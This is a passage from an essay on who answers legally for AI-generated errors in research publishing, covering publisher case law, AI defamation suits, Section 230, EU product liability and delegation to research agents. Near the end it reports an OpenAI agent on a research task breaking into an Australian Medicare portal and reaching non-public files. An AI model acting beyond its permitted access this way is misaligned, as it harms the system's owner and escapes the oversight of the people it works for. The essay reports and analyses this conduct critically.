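*Jones* is closer to the dosing table. A nursing student was injured when she treated her constipation with a hydrogen peroxide enema after consulting a nursing textbook. Editors at the publisher, Lippincott, had read the book only "for clarity and organization", and nobody at the company had checked its medical accuracy. The judge therefore found that Lippincott had not taken responsibility for the contents and was not liable to the student. He left the claim against the author undecided. He also noted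 that a publisher is liable for what its own employees write, which could matter when a journal's paid staff write an article.

Drug information companies have mostly won too. In a court brief, Wolters Kluwer Health (2011), which licenses the leaflets that pharmacists hand out with medicines, cited rulings from New Jersey and Arkansas, among others, that publishers of such leaflets owe patients no duty. As a defendant, it had reason to cite the cases that favoured it. In another case that year, *Slater v. Hoffmann-La Roche*, a federal judge in Pennsylvania let a claim against Wolters Kluwer survive an early challenge. The defence lawyers who write as Bexis (2011) noted that the test at that stage was loose, and later pointed out that the judge had only speculated that such a claim could exist.

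The main European case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021). An Austrian newspaper printed a column by an expert in herbal medicine that mistakenly recommended leaving grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader left it on her ankle for about three hours, had a toxic skin reaction and sued the publisher.

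The claimant relied on the EU's product liability directive, which makes producers strictly liable for defective products. The court held that the newspaper was not defective because the advice was a service, which the directive does not cover, and the newspaper was only the medium for it. The court also found that the advice did not concern the newspaper's presentation or use. The publisher, the printer and the author were therefore not strictly liable. The court left open claims based on fault, so the patient in the methotrexate case could still argue that the journal or the author had been careless. *Product Liability for Information products*, a commentary in the *European Review of Private Law*, accepts the court's answer but not every argument for it.

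### Whether cheap checks change the answer

In 1991, the only way to check a mushroom guide was to pay an expert to go through it. A journal can now run a program that compares every dose in a manuscript with the official prescribing information and sends the author a query about any mismatch. That check would probably have caught the methotrexate dose given as "daily".

Such a program does not weaken the argument that a book's contents are ideas and expression, or the distinction in *Krone* between a product and a service. The EU's new product liability directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, covers software, but its preamble excludes information such as the contents of e-books. The ease of checking also does not answer Lord Bridge's objection, which was to the unlimited number of people who might rely on a statement.

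Other reasons in *Winter* look weaker when applied to medical journals. The court refused to require warnings because Putnam would have had to analyse the whole book, but a journal can check its doses without analysing anything else. Drawing a line is also easier, because "drug doses in medical journals" is a much clearer category than books about dangerous activities. And Putnam only distributed the book, whereas a journal picks reviewers, requests changes and often charges authors for the process.

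American courts have sometimes held a whole industry careless for ignoring a cheap precaution. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugs lost their barges in a storm that a radio weather report would have warned them about. The tugs' owners were liable even though most of the industry did not supply radios. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* reports that the UK taskforce similarly found that professionals may be liable for failing to use AI when a competent colleague would have used it. But these rules help decide whether someone who owed a duty broke it. The tug owners plainly owed one to the cargo's owners, whereas courts have held that publishers owe none to readers.

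*Jones* also gives publishers a bad incentive not to check accuracy, since Lippincott avoided liability partly because it had not checked the book. The Ninth Circuit noted that a publisher may take on a duty voluntarily, as *Good Housekeeping* magazine did when it examined a product and issued a limited warranty. The magazine had to answer for the product, which carried its seal and turned out to be defective.

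In April 2025, Springer Nature announced a tool for detecting irrelevant references, as Retraction Watch reported, and Topaz and colleagues want papers to carry a marker of reference integrity. A patient's lawyer might compare that marker to the magazine's seal. The comparison should fail in the methotrexate case, because the marker would cover references, not doses. Courts could avoid giving publishers a reason to check less by holding them only to the checks they say they have done.

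The patient would have her best case against a publisher if someone had reported the wrong dose before she fell ill and the journal had left it online. The publisher would have had to check only one line of a table, and fixing it would have suppressed no ideas. *Winter* did not involve a publisher that knew of the error, so a court could find a duty in the patient's case without overruling *Winter*.

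### People falsely described or credited

Publishers have much less protection when a false statement damages someone's reputation. A journal that prints a defamatory claim is normally liable along with the author. Under American law, private individuals must usually prove at least carelessness, and public figures must prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was. The law firm Haynes Boone, in *Defamation in the AI Age*, imagines a sportswriter who asks an AI tool about a college football player and, without checking the answer, reports that he was arrested for drunk driving. The arrested man was another player with the same name. The player who was not arrested sues the writer, the newspaper and the AI company. The writer's failure to check would be good evidence of carelessness.

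Crediting someone with a paper they never wrote is also a false statement about them, but it seldom harms their reputation. According to *Tip of iceberg* (2026), one paper in the *Lancet* audit, on a bladder surgery technique, attributed its invented references to real urologists. A reader is unlikely to think less of a urologist who appears to have written one more urology paper. Retraction Watch found that the *DARU* paper credited the Stanford researcher John Ioannidis with an article whose link leads to a study of rabbit hips, an error that reflects worse on the paper than on him.

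Suppose, however, that the review had cited an invented paper by a real rheumatologist in support of daily methotrexate. Her colleagues might think she had recommended a dangerous dose, so she would have a much better claim. The law firm Quinn Emanuel says in *Defamation in the AI Era* that a false attribution can defame by implying something harmful.

In England she would also have to show serious harm to her reputation under the Defamation Act 2013. The Act protects statements on scientific matters in academic journals if the editor and at least one independent expert reviewed them before publication. Malice defeats that protection, and so would the lack of a genuine review. A journal could therefore lose the protection if somebody had manipulated its peer review, or if it printed its editors' own article without outside review.

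Someone who mainly wants a false attribution removed may have a quicker route through data protection law. A lawyer at Thompson Coburn (2026) found that a website had attributed invented quotations to him. The site refused to remove one of them until the firm invoked his rights under UK data protection law. Academic publishers have some exemptions from that law, so a journal could resist longer, but most would presumably correct the reference when asked.

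### Warranties and indemnities

Authors usually sign an agreement with the publisher before publication, and it can change who ultimately pays after a court ruling. In a warranty, the author promises that something is true, typically that the article is original, infringes nobody's rights and defames nobody. Some agreements also include a promise that the article contains no instructions that could cause injury. In an indemnity, the author promises to cover the publisher's losses if a warranty turns out to be false or somebody sues. Some journals ask for no indemnity.

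An author's promises to the publisher do not bind a harmed patient, who can sue whomever she likes, but they can matter after the lawsuit. If she sues the journal's publisher in the United States and loses, as *Winter* suggests she would, the publisher will usually still have to pay its own lawyers. If its defence cost $200,000, a broad indemnity could let it ask the author for that amount, even though no court had found that it owed the patient anything.

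An indemnity can also make an author pay even if the author was not careless. A warranty that the article contains no harmful instructions is false if the article gives a wrong dose, however carefully the author checked it. This is close to strict liability, which the courts in *Winter* and *Krone* refused to impose on publishers. Few authors could pay such a claim, and an employer's insurance may not cover promises made in a private contract. Publishers therefore cannot count on recovering much, so they still have some reason to check manuscripts themselves.

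When one author signs for all, a student who is the corresponding author may make promises on behalf of colleagues who never read the terms. Authors can ask the publisher to limit the warranty to what they knew after reasonable checks. That limit would protect someone in Topaz's position, but not an author who never compared the chatbot's table with the prescribing information.

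## Claims against model developers and tool vendors

An author who has to compensate a publisher or an injured patient may want the company behind the AI tool to pay part of the compensation. The patient could also sue that company directly. The tool's terms of use cannot limit the patient's claim because, unlike the author, she has not accepted them.

### What users agree to

OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024 are a good example of the terms model developers set. Users accept that output may be inaccurate, agree not to treat it as their only source of facts, and must check it before using or sharing it. OpenAI caps its total liability at $100 or the amount the user paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Suppose an author pays $20 a month for ChatGPT, then loses a $4,000 publication fee and a grant when a paper is retracted because ChatGPT invented references. Even if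 a court found OpenAI at fault, the author could recover at most $240.

Microsoft's October 2025 terms for the consumer version of Copilot went further. They described Copilot as "for entertainment purposes only" and told users not to rely on it for important advice, although the company promotes it for office work. When the press noticed the phrase in April 2026, Microsoft called it outdated and promised to change it. Users also had to indemnify Microsoft against claims arising from their use of Copilot, whereas OpenAI required this only of businesses. Microsoft's general services agreement caps damages at one month's fee, or $10 if the service is free.

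Those terms did not cover Microsoft 365 Copilot, which employers license for their staff. An academic who uses it through a university account depends on Microsoft's contract with the university and may have no contract claim of their own.

Elicit, a research assistant that searches papers and extracts their findings, has been more informative about accuracy. Its help pages told users to assume that around 90% of what they see is accurate, so an author who extracts 200 results from trials can expect about 20 errors. Publishing a figure also creates a small legal risk for the company, because a user could allege misrepresentation if the tool were much less accurate.

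Elicit is a tool vendor that builds on other companies' models. A vendor that buys access to OpenAI's models accepts business terms that require it to evaluate the output itself and indemnify OpenAI against claims over the vendor's application. OpenAI's liability to the vendor is also capped, at a year's fees. The vendor's own terms then require users to check the output. An author who uses the tool may also have signed a publishing agreement promising to cover the publisher's losses. On paper, the author can therefore owe indemnities to both the company whose tool produced the error and the publisher.

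OpenAI and Microsoft both promise, on certain conditions, to defend paying business customers who are sued for copyright infringement over the output. That promise could cover copied text, but not a false dose or a fabricated reference.

Courts will not always enforce these terms. In the United Kingdom, for example, a business cannot exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its own negligence. But most affected authors lose time, money or reputation, and courts will often enforce the caps on such losses.

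### *Walters v. OpenAI*

People who never accepted the terms have mostly sued for defamation. In the best-known American case, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint in a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT produced a fictitious answer after several failed attempts (Tedone, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, 2026). The real complaint had nothing to do with Mark Walters, a radio host, but ChatGPT's version accused him of fraud and embezzlement (Covington, *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI*, 2025). Walters sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge, Tracie Cason, ruled against him without a trial, giving three independent reasons.

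First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce pure fiction, and he had seen repeated warnings that it could make mistakes. The lawsuit was also more recent than the model's training data. He worked out within 90 minutes that the accusation was invented.

Second, Walters could not show fault. He argued that releasing ChatGPT while knowing that it invents things was negligent in itself. The judge answered that this would amount to strict liability, because no amount of care would satisfy such a rule. Walters needed evidence of what a reasonable company would have done differently, and he offered none. He also had to meet the stricter "actual malice" test for public figures. OpenAI's expert described the company's efforts to reduce errors as industry-leading, and Walters did not rebut the testimony.

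Third, Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual damage.

Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, thinks the case was so weak that other courts can learn little from it. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, he points out that if warnings alone were enough to defeat a suit of this kind, nobody could ever win one. He also worries about the reference to industry standards, because OpenAI is big enough to set the standard that a court would then apply to it.

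A better-prepared claimant could supply the evidence of negligence that Walters lacked, at least for references. The Massachusetts librarians could find nearly every article cited by two tools that looked papers up, but only a minority of those cited by ChatGPT. A company that still let its model write references from memory, when competitors' tools already looked them up, would have trouble arguing that its precautions were reasonable. But the injured patient in the methotrexate example would first have to show that the developer owed her a duty of care, which would be even harder than showing that the review's author did.

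The reasoning on warnings is also an awkward fit for scholarly publishing. Riehl never printed the accusation. If an author does print one, readers see it without ChatGPT's warnings. American courts often hold the original speaker responsible for others repeating a statement if that was reasonable to expect, and a company that sells a drafting tool should expect people to publish what the tool drafts. The company would reply that the author received the warnings and was supposed to check the output.

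### What courts have decided since

Three American cases have moved forward since *Walters*, all against Google. Two concern AI Overviews, the summaries that Google displays above its search results.

James Keene pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997 and then helped the FBI gather evidence against a suspected serial killer in return for a pardon. His story became the television series *Black Bird*. According to his complaint, AI Overviews in 2025 described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women, and each one cited and linked to a Wikipedia page that did not contain the claim.

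Google relied on *Walters*, but on 14 September 2026 a federal judge in Illinois, Thomas Durkin, rejected the comparison. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) quotes much of his opinion. He could not settle at that stage whether users saw a disclaimer, because that fact was disputed. He also distinguished a journalist who asks a chatbot to write something, after many signs that it is unreliable, from a person who uses a search engine to look up a fact. Google argued that users could check the linked page. Durkin thought the link made matters worse, since readers would assume that the overview summarised the page and see no need for further research. He let the case proceed on three of the four statements.

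That reasoning matters for references because authors who use a literature search tool want facts, as Keene's searchers did, and an invented citation makes a false sentence seem credible, just as a link to Wikipedia does. But journals require authors to verify their sources, a rule that doesn't apply to someone looking up a celebrity's net worth. A court could therefore expect an author to be as sceptical as Riehl.

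In the Delaware chatbot case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck claims that Google's AI tools falsely accused him of sexual assault, among other things. According to Judge Meghan Adams's opinion (Adams, 2026), he complained publicly to the company in 2023 and 2024 and wrote to its legal department twice in the summer of 2025. All 22 statements he is suing over came after those letters. In July, Adams refused to dismiss the case. She read *Walters* as a decision based on evidence gathered before trial, and no one had yet gathered any in Starbuck's case.

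At this stage, the Delaware test is only whether the claimant could possibly succeed. Adams therefore accepted, for now, Starbuck's allegation that Google's AI had admitted to giving 2,843,917 users false information about him and to having a deliberate bias. Google objected that Starbuck was calling the tool a habitual liar while asking the court to believe it on this point. The objection is fair, because a chatbot that invents a criminal record can also invent a user count. The letters are much better evidence, because a public figure suing a company must show what the responsible people there knew, and a warning that reached them may be the only practical way to do it. Starbuck had dropped an earlier suit against Meta, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

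Keene is relying on warnings too. He says he complained three times and that Google apologised. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that his amended complaint, filed on 14 October, alleges that false overviews continued into late September 2026. He has not yet proved any of this.

Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, may have the strongest claim of the three. Its customers began cancelling contracts in late 2024 after reading on Google that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state attorney general over deceptive sales, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. The government had never sued it. One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract, and the company puts its 2024 losses at $24.7 million. The law professor Eugene Volokh considers the case much stronger than earlier ones because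 Wolf River does not appear to be a public figure and seems able to prove financial loss (The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business*, 2026). In January 2026, a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota state court, without ruling on the merits, because Google had tried to move it too late.

A Munich court has gone further and ruled against Google. AI Overviews had linked the claimants, a group of companies, to an alleged fraud scheme. They sent Google a formal warning, but when they searched again on 10 February 2026, the answer was similar in substance, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*. The court treated the overview as Google's own statement because it combined material from several sources into an answer that none of them contained. The court also rejected Google's arguments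 that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly, Connor reported for Deutsche Welle. It ordered Google to stop making the claims. Google said in June that it would appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling*). Under German law, a claimant can obtain such an order without proving carelessness, which makes it easier to get than damages.

Companies cannot comply with such orders as easily as a journal can delete a line, because a model generates new text each time, and the next false statement may be worded differently or contain a different accusation. In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to print certain people's names. One was Jonathan Turley, a law professor whom it had earlier falsely accused of sexual harassment. For a scientist, such a block could be worse than a false citation, since the tool would stop mentioning the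 papers they did write.

### Whether Section 230 protects generated text

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 gives American internet companies a powerful defence against many claims over content. Under it, a court may not treat an online service as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider". If a reader posts a libel in the comments under an article, only the reader is liable. The defence does not cover content that the service is even partly responsible for creating or developing.

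A chatbot's company seems to fall on the wrong side of that line, since its own product writes the sentence. Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law as a congressman, agrees that it does not protect AI companies, according to Reason. The law firm Crowell & Moring takes the opposite view in *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, which builds on a 2023 Supreme Court decision that treated Twitter's recommendation algorithm as a passive channel for other people's posts.

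The comparison with a pipe fails for a fabricated reference, because nobody else supplied the nonexistent paper for the tool to pass on. The comparison works better when a search tool quotes a real abstract that is wrong. Many errors fall between these cases, such as a summary that overstates a paper's findings, and there the vendor has at least contributed to the false part.

The few rulings so far point the same way. In March 2026, a court refused to apply Section 230 in *Bouck v. Meta* because Facebook's generative AI had allegedly helped write the advertisements at issue. In another case that month, Meta won on Section 230 because the claimants had focused on how its algorithm amplified advertisements. Goldman (2026) reports in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* that the court later dismissed the *Bouck* suit anyway, under federal securities law. In July,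 Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) described courts as increasingly reluctant to apply the protection at the dismissal stage in such cases.

AI companies do not seem to have much faith in the Section 230 defence either. Google did not use it when it asked the Delaware court to dismiss Starbuck's suit, and Character.AI, a chatbot company, had not used it in a suit that Fortune (2025) covered. No appeal court has settled whether Section 230 protects generated text, but a vendor would be unwise to count on it.

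### The EU's new product liability rules

Defamation law helps only people whose reputation is harmed. Someone physically injured would rather sue over a defective product, because that liability is usually strict. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* replaces the 1985 law, which did not help the injured reader in the *Krone* case. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers only products sold after that date, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

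The EU's new product liability rules cover software, including AI systems, whether it comes with a device, stands alone or runs as an online service (Pliauskaite, 2024, *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*). The main exception is free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Under the directive's preamble, the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer (DataGuidance, *EU*).

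A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court considers how the company presented the product, how people can reasonably be expected to use it, and whether it can keep learning after release. The preamble states that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A warning under a chat window about possible mistakes would therefore help a company much less than it helped OpenAI in Georgia.

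Only individuals can claim, and only for certain losses:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used only for professional purposes
- loss or corruption of data that the person does not use professionally

Financial loss alone does not support a claim. If an AI agent wiped a scientist's family photographs and laboratory data, the scientist might have a claim for the photographs but would have none for the data.

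Claimants also get help with evidence, though they must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Once they show that their claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. For a chatbot, that might include test results on error rates and any surviving record of the conversation. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

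Several other rules favour the claimant. A company cannot limit this liability by contract, so a $100 cap would not bind an injured person. The vendor and the developer whose model is a component of its product can both be liable for the whole amount. Neither can reduce what it owes the claimant because someone else, such as a careless author, also contributed to the harm. The defence for defects that nobody could have discovered when the product went on sale does not help with hallucination, which is a well-known failing.

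This may still not help the patient who took methotrexate daily, because the directive does not treat information as a product. A company would argue that a wrong dose is information, like the advice about horseradish. The patient would answer that the software is the product and that the wrong dose shows it is unsafe.

The patient's argument would be hard to rebut if the program calculated doses, because a calculator that gives wrong answers is broken. It is less certain for a chatbot that writes about medicine, and weaker still once an author has copied the chatbot's answer into a journal article, because her doctor then relied on the article. The Court of Justice decided *Krone* under the old law but has not yet ruled on this distinction under the new one, and I expect that to take years.

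In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people who must prove fault. If a claimant had shown that a company broke a duty of care, a court could have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's harmful output. For systems that EU law does not class as high-risk, probably including ordinary writing assistants, the presumption would have applied only where proof was excessively difficult. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so claims for financial loss and for harm from mere information still depend on each member state's fault rules.

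### American product claims and California's AB 316

American claimants have found a possible way around *Winter*, in which the Ninth Circuit held that a book's contents are not a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother's suit over her teenage son's suicide proceed, as Tech Policy Press' *May 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2025) reports. The suit called Character.AI's chatbot platform a defective product. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, rather than ideas or expression within it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the theory has not been tested at trial.

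A claimant in a research case could use the same distinction. She would argue that a medical writing tool is badly designed if it generates doses without looking them up in the official prescribing information, not that the sentence about the dose was defective.

In California, under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still raise other defences, including that their conduct did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was partly to blame.

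California's AB 316 changes little for a company like Microsoft, whose best argument is that the author should have checked Copilot's output. It may matter more to authors, since it covers people who use AI as well as those who build it. A Californian author could not defend against a lawsuit by saying that Copilot made up the data on its own, just as researchers with National Science Foundation grants cannot use that defense against a fabrication charge.

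### Whether developers and vendors should pay

The argument for making these companies pay is mostly that they can prevent the errors with the least effort. An author sees an invented reference perhaps once in a career, while a developer can measure the rate across thousands of test questions before release. Developers can then lower the rate through training, vendors can add a database lookup, and each improvement protects every user. Checking all 125.6 million references in the *Lancet* audit by hand would take authors about two million hours, at a minute each. Companies also have less reason to fix a fluent but unreliable tool if they keep the profits and others bear the losses from its mistakes.

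One argument against holding developers liable is that they do not know how their models' output will be used. A request to turn ten numbers into references might come from a student practising the format or from someone finishing a treatment guideline. The author knows the purpose, has the sources and can check the references in minutes. Authors would have less reason to check if they could make OpenAI pay for the errors. The judge in *Walters* added that a company liable for every mistake could not operate a language model at all, however careful it was. Developers might also respond to liability by making their models refuse medical questions, including the many that they answer correctly.

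I find the argument about prevention persuasive for vendors and much less so for developers. A vendor that sells a tool for finding or formatting references knows what users will do with the output. It can add a database lookup, and it has invited people to rely on the tool for that purpose. If it skips the lookup, it should have to compensate people for the resulting harm. A company that offers a general model to everyone has made no comparable promise about references. It should instead have to give an honest account of how often the model is wrong, so that vendors and users can decide what to check, and respond promptly when someone reports a specific falsehood.

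This rule's weakness is that vendors are often small. A start-up might go bankrupt after one serious injury, and OpenAI's business terms would limit what the start-up could recover from the developer. The EU protects an injured person better by letting her pursue either company for the full amount. The directive does not cover lost fees or retracted papers, but there is less reason to override the contracts for those losses, since authors can avoid them by checking the output.

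### Whether anyone had a claim over the Copilot references

The PNAS commentary comes closest to supporting a claim against a vendor, since Microsoft's product apparently failed at a job that ordinary software does reliably. But if its authors used the free consumer version, they had agreed not to rely on it for anything important and could recover at most $10. If they used a university licence, the university held the contract. In a negligence suit, Microsoft would point out that PNAS required the authors to verify the output and that they did not.

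PNAS lost staff time and perhaps some reputation. It had no contract with Microsoft, and without one, courts seldom award damages for purely financial loss. PNAS might have a claim against the authors under their publishing agreement, but suing two researchers over a commentary would cost far more than it recovered.

Readers who searched for the missing papers, and any scholars falsely credited with them, suffered too little harm to sue. The EU directive would not help them, because nobody was injured or lost personal property or data, and the error predates the directive by more than a year. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI has had to pay anyone, so they have nothing to dispute between themselves.

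## Handing research work to AI agents so that someone can answer for it

The two PNAS authors gave Copilot one clerical job and could have checked the result in a few minutes. An AI agent can now do most of a study, searching the literature, running the analysis and drafting the paper while deciding for itself what to do next. King distinguishes such systems from assistants that work under close human direction, and warns that automated science could also automate error. A researcher who delegates this much will not have seen most of the steps behind the paper, but journals, universities and courts will still expect a person to answer for it. In *Shaping the Digital Future of ErUM Research* (2025), a workshop report from German physics and astronomy, Di Bella, Bürger and colleagues also conclude that human researchers remain accountable for scientific outcomes.

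Taken together, the rules on publication, misconduct and liability imply six conditions for delegating work so that somebody can answer for it:

1. A named person agrees, before the work starts, to answer for it.
2. That person sets the agent's task and its limits, including which data it may use and when it must stop and ask.
3. A record shows which model and version ran, what it did, and which parts a person checked.
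4. The named person has a real chance to check, which takes time, skill and access to the sources.
5. Somebody has the power to stop the agent while it works and to correct its output after publication.
6. People whom an error harms can get a remedy, such as a correction, an apology or money.

No single set of rules covers all six. Journals require named authors but seldom ask whether those authors had time to check anything. Courts can award money, but only years later and only for harm the law recognises.

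Researchers have long delegated work to students and assistants on roughly these terms. But a student remembers the work and shares responsibility for it, while an agent's later account of its work may just be more generated text. A record made at the time therefore matters more when an agent does the work.

### Four failures outside research

Lawyers, an airline, a consulting firm and an AI company have each had to answer publicly for a machine's work, and something different was missing in each case.

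Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York over an injury he said he suffered on a flight. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, did the legal research with ChatGPT, and in March 2023 the firm filed a brief that relied on court decisions ChatGPT had invented. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without reading any of the decisions. When Avianca's lawyers could not find them, the judge, Kevin Castel, ordered LoDuca to produce copies. Mata's lawyers then filed texts that ChatGPT had also made up.

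In June 2023, Castel fined the two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* and their firm $5,000. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge falsely credited with an invented decision. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but he objected that the lawyers had not checked the decisions and had stood by them after Avianca raised questions. He wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted what they had done at that point.

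LoDuca was like a senior author who signs a paper without reading it. He had agreed to answer for the brief and could have looked up every case in a legal database within an hour, so it was fair to blame him.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the person harmed had not chosen the tool. After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after the journey, and Air Canada refused to pay.

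Air Canada argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a company's website against another, and in February 2024 he ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. California's AB 316 now rules out an argument similar to Air Canada's.

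A research group that puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about its data would be in much the same position as Air Canada. The group would have chosen the tool and could test it, while the people asking would have reason to trust the answers.

The Australian government paid Deloitte about A$440,000 for a report, much like a research paper, reviewing a system that penalises unemployed people who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, read the published report in 2025 and found references to nonexistent works and an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October, Deloitte issued a corrected version, disclosing that the firm had used a generative AI tool, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The government department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

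The government got some money back because it had a contract and had paid in stages. The scholars whom the report credited with nonexistent works had no contract with Deloitte, and neither did anyone outside the government who relied on the report. Deloitte answered for the errors as a firm, and the public never learned who should have checked the references. A university that commissions a literature review could ask for a refund clause and the name of the person who will check the citations.

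In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Portal, an Australian government website with data on the country's public health insurance. *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026) reports that the agent was working on a health research task, and *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI did not tell the government until September.

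The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, raised the breach in a speech to the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the slow disclosure, according to Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026). Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (2026) describes officials as furious. The government may have caused some of the delay itself, since emails and texts cited in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reveal delays in Canberra too.

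The harm from this research task did not depend on publication. The agent had gone beyond any limit that the portal's owner would have accepted, and nobody stopped it. The owner could not look for other damage while OpenAI stayed silent. Records existed, but there were so many that they were hard to use. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI was reviewing 50 petabytes of them, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day, when it notified a sixth Australian government site.

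Developers can build research agents that ask for approval before acting. Anthropic says its Claude Science product drafts a plan, asks before it accesses new computing resources, and lets the user review or revoke any decision. This lets the researcher stop the work. But someone who gets fifty requests a day will soon approve them without reading, so it is better to set most limits in advance and have the agent ask only about steps that matter.

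### Why the law treats an AI agent as an instrument

The word "agent" has a different meaning in law, where it refers to a person or company that agrees to act for someone else, the principal, under the principal's control. Estate agents and most employees are examples. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency, from 2006, states that a computer program cannot be an agent or a principal. It describes programs as instruments of the people who use them, and says that a program's malfunction has the same legal consequences for its user as any other instrument's, even if nobody could have anticipated it.

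Someone who delegates work to an AI agent lacks an excuse that is sometimes available to someone who delegates to a person. If a laboratory sends an employee to buy a microscope and the employee orders a sports car, the laboratory can usually refuse to pay, because the employee had no authority to buy the car and the dealer should have known. The dealer can then pursue the employee. An AI agent has no authority of its own to exceed and no money, so the person who set it to work cannot pass responsibility to it. In its approach to misconduct, the National Science Foundation similarly counts fabrication through AI tools as something a person does.

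But the same classification can leave a harmed person worse off. An employer normally has to pay for an employee's careless mistakes at work, whereas the owner of an instrument usually has to pay only if the owner was careless. If a research assistant accidentally posts patients' records online, the university is liable even if the supervisor was not at fault. If an AI agent does the same thing, a patient may have to show that someone at the university was careless in choosing the agent, limiting its access or watching it.

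Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, argued in 2024 that the law should treat AI programs as risky agents that have no intentions, and judge the people who use them by objective standards of conduct. A stricter rule would make users answer for an agent's mistakes as employers do for an employee's. The case for it is that the user chose the task and keeps the benefit, and that a patient whose records leak is harmed equally whether an agent or an employee leaked them. The case against it is that an employer can interview, train and discipline staff, whereas a small laboratory cannot look inside a model that another company trained. I would accept the stricter rule for leaked records and physical injury, where victims can do nothing to protect themselves. Authors already have a duty to correct a false claim in their paper, even if they were not at fault.

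### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can fairly answer for what a learning machine does. Andreas Matthias, who named the problem the "responsibility gap" in 2004, argued roughly as follows. We can justly hold people responsible only if they knew what was happening and had enough control over it. A machine that learns does not follow fixed rules that its makers wrote, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict everything it will do. The machine cannot be responsible either, so society must give up such machines or accept harms that nobody is responsible for.

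One reply to Matthias is that people control the decision to use the machine. A dog's owner cannot predict a particular bite but can keep the dog on a lead, and few people think that a bite leaves a gap in responsibility. An author who knows that AI agents misreport papers and submits an agent's draft unread is in the same position. Matthias could answer that some errors get past every reasonable precaution, and that it is unfair to blame the user for those.

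He would be right about blame. In 2021, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci separated gaps in culpability from gaps in accountability, a distinction that answers much of Matthias's argument for research. Authors who deserve no blame for an error can still explain and correct it. The remaining gap is in compensation when a careful author's error injures someone, and insurance or strict liability would close it better than looking for someone to blame.

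In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the opposite danger, that a person becomes a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it, and so protects the system and its makers. One of her examples is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, for which many people blamed the operators. A light on their control panel had misled them into thinking a valve was closed, when it showed only that the system had signaled the valve to close.

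Research groups could easily make someone answerable for errors that person had little chance to catch. For example, a professor's agent might draft a review article overnight, leaving a doctoral student four hours to verify 200 citations before the deadline. The file names the student as the checker, so when a reader finds an error, the professor can point to the file. arXiv's ban applies to every listed author, so it would at least reach both of them if both were listed.

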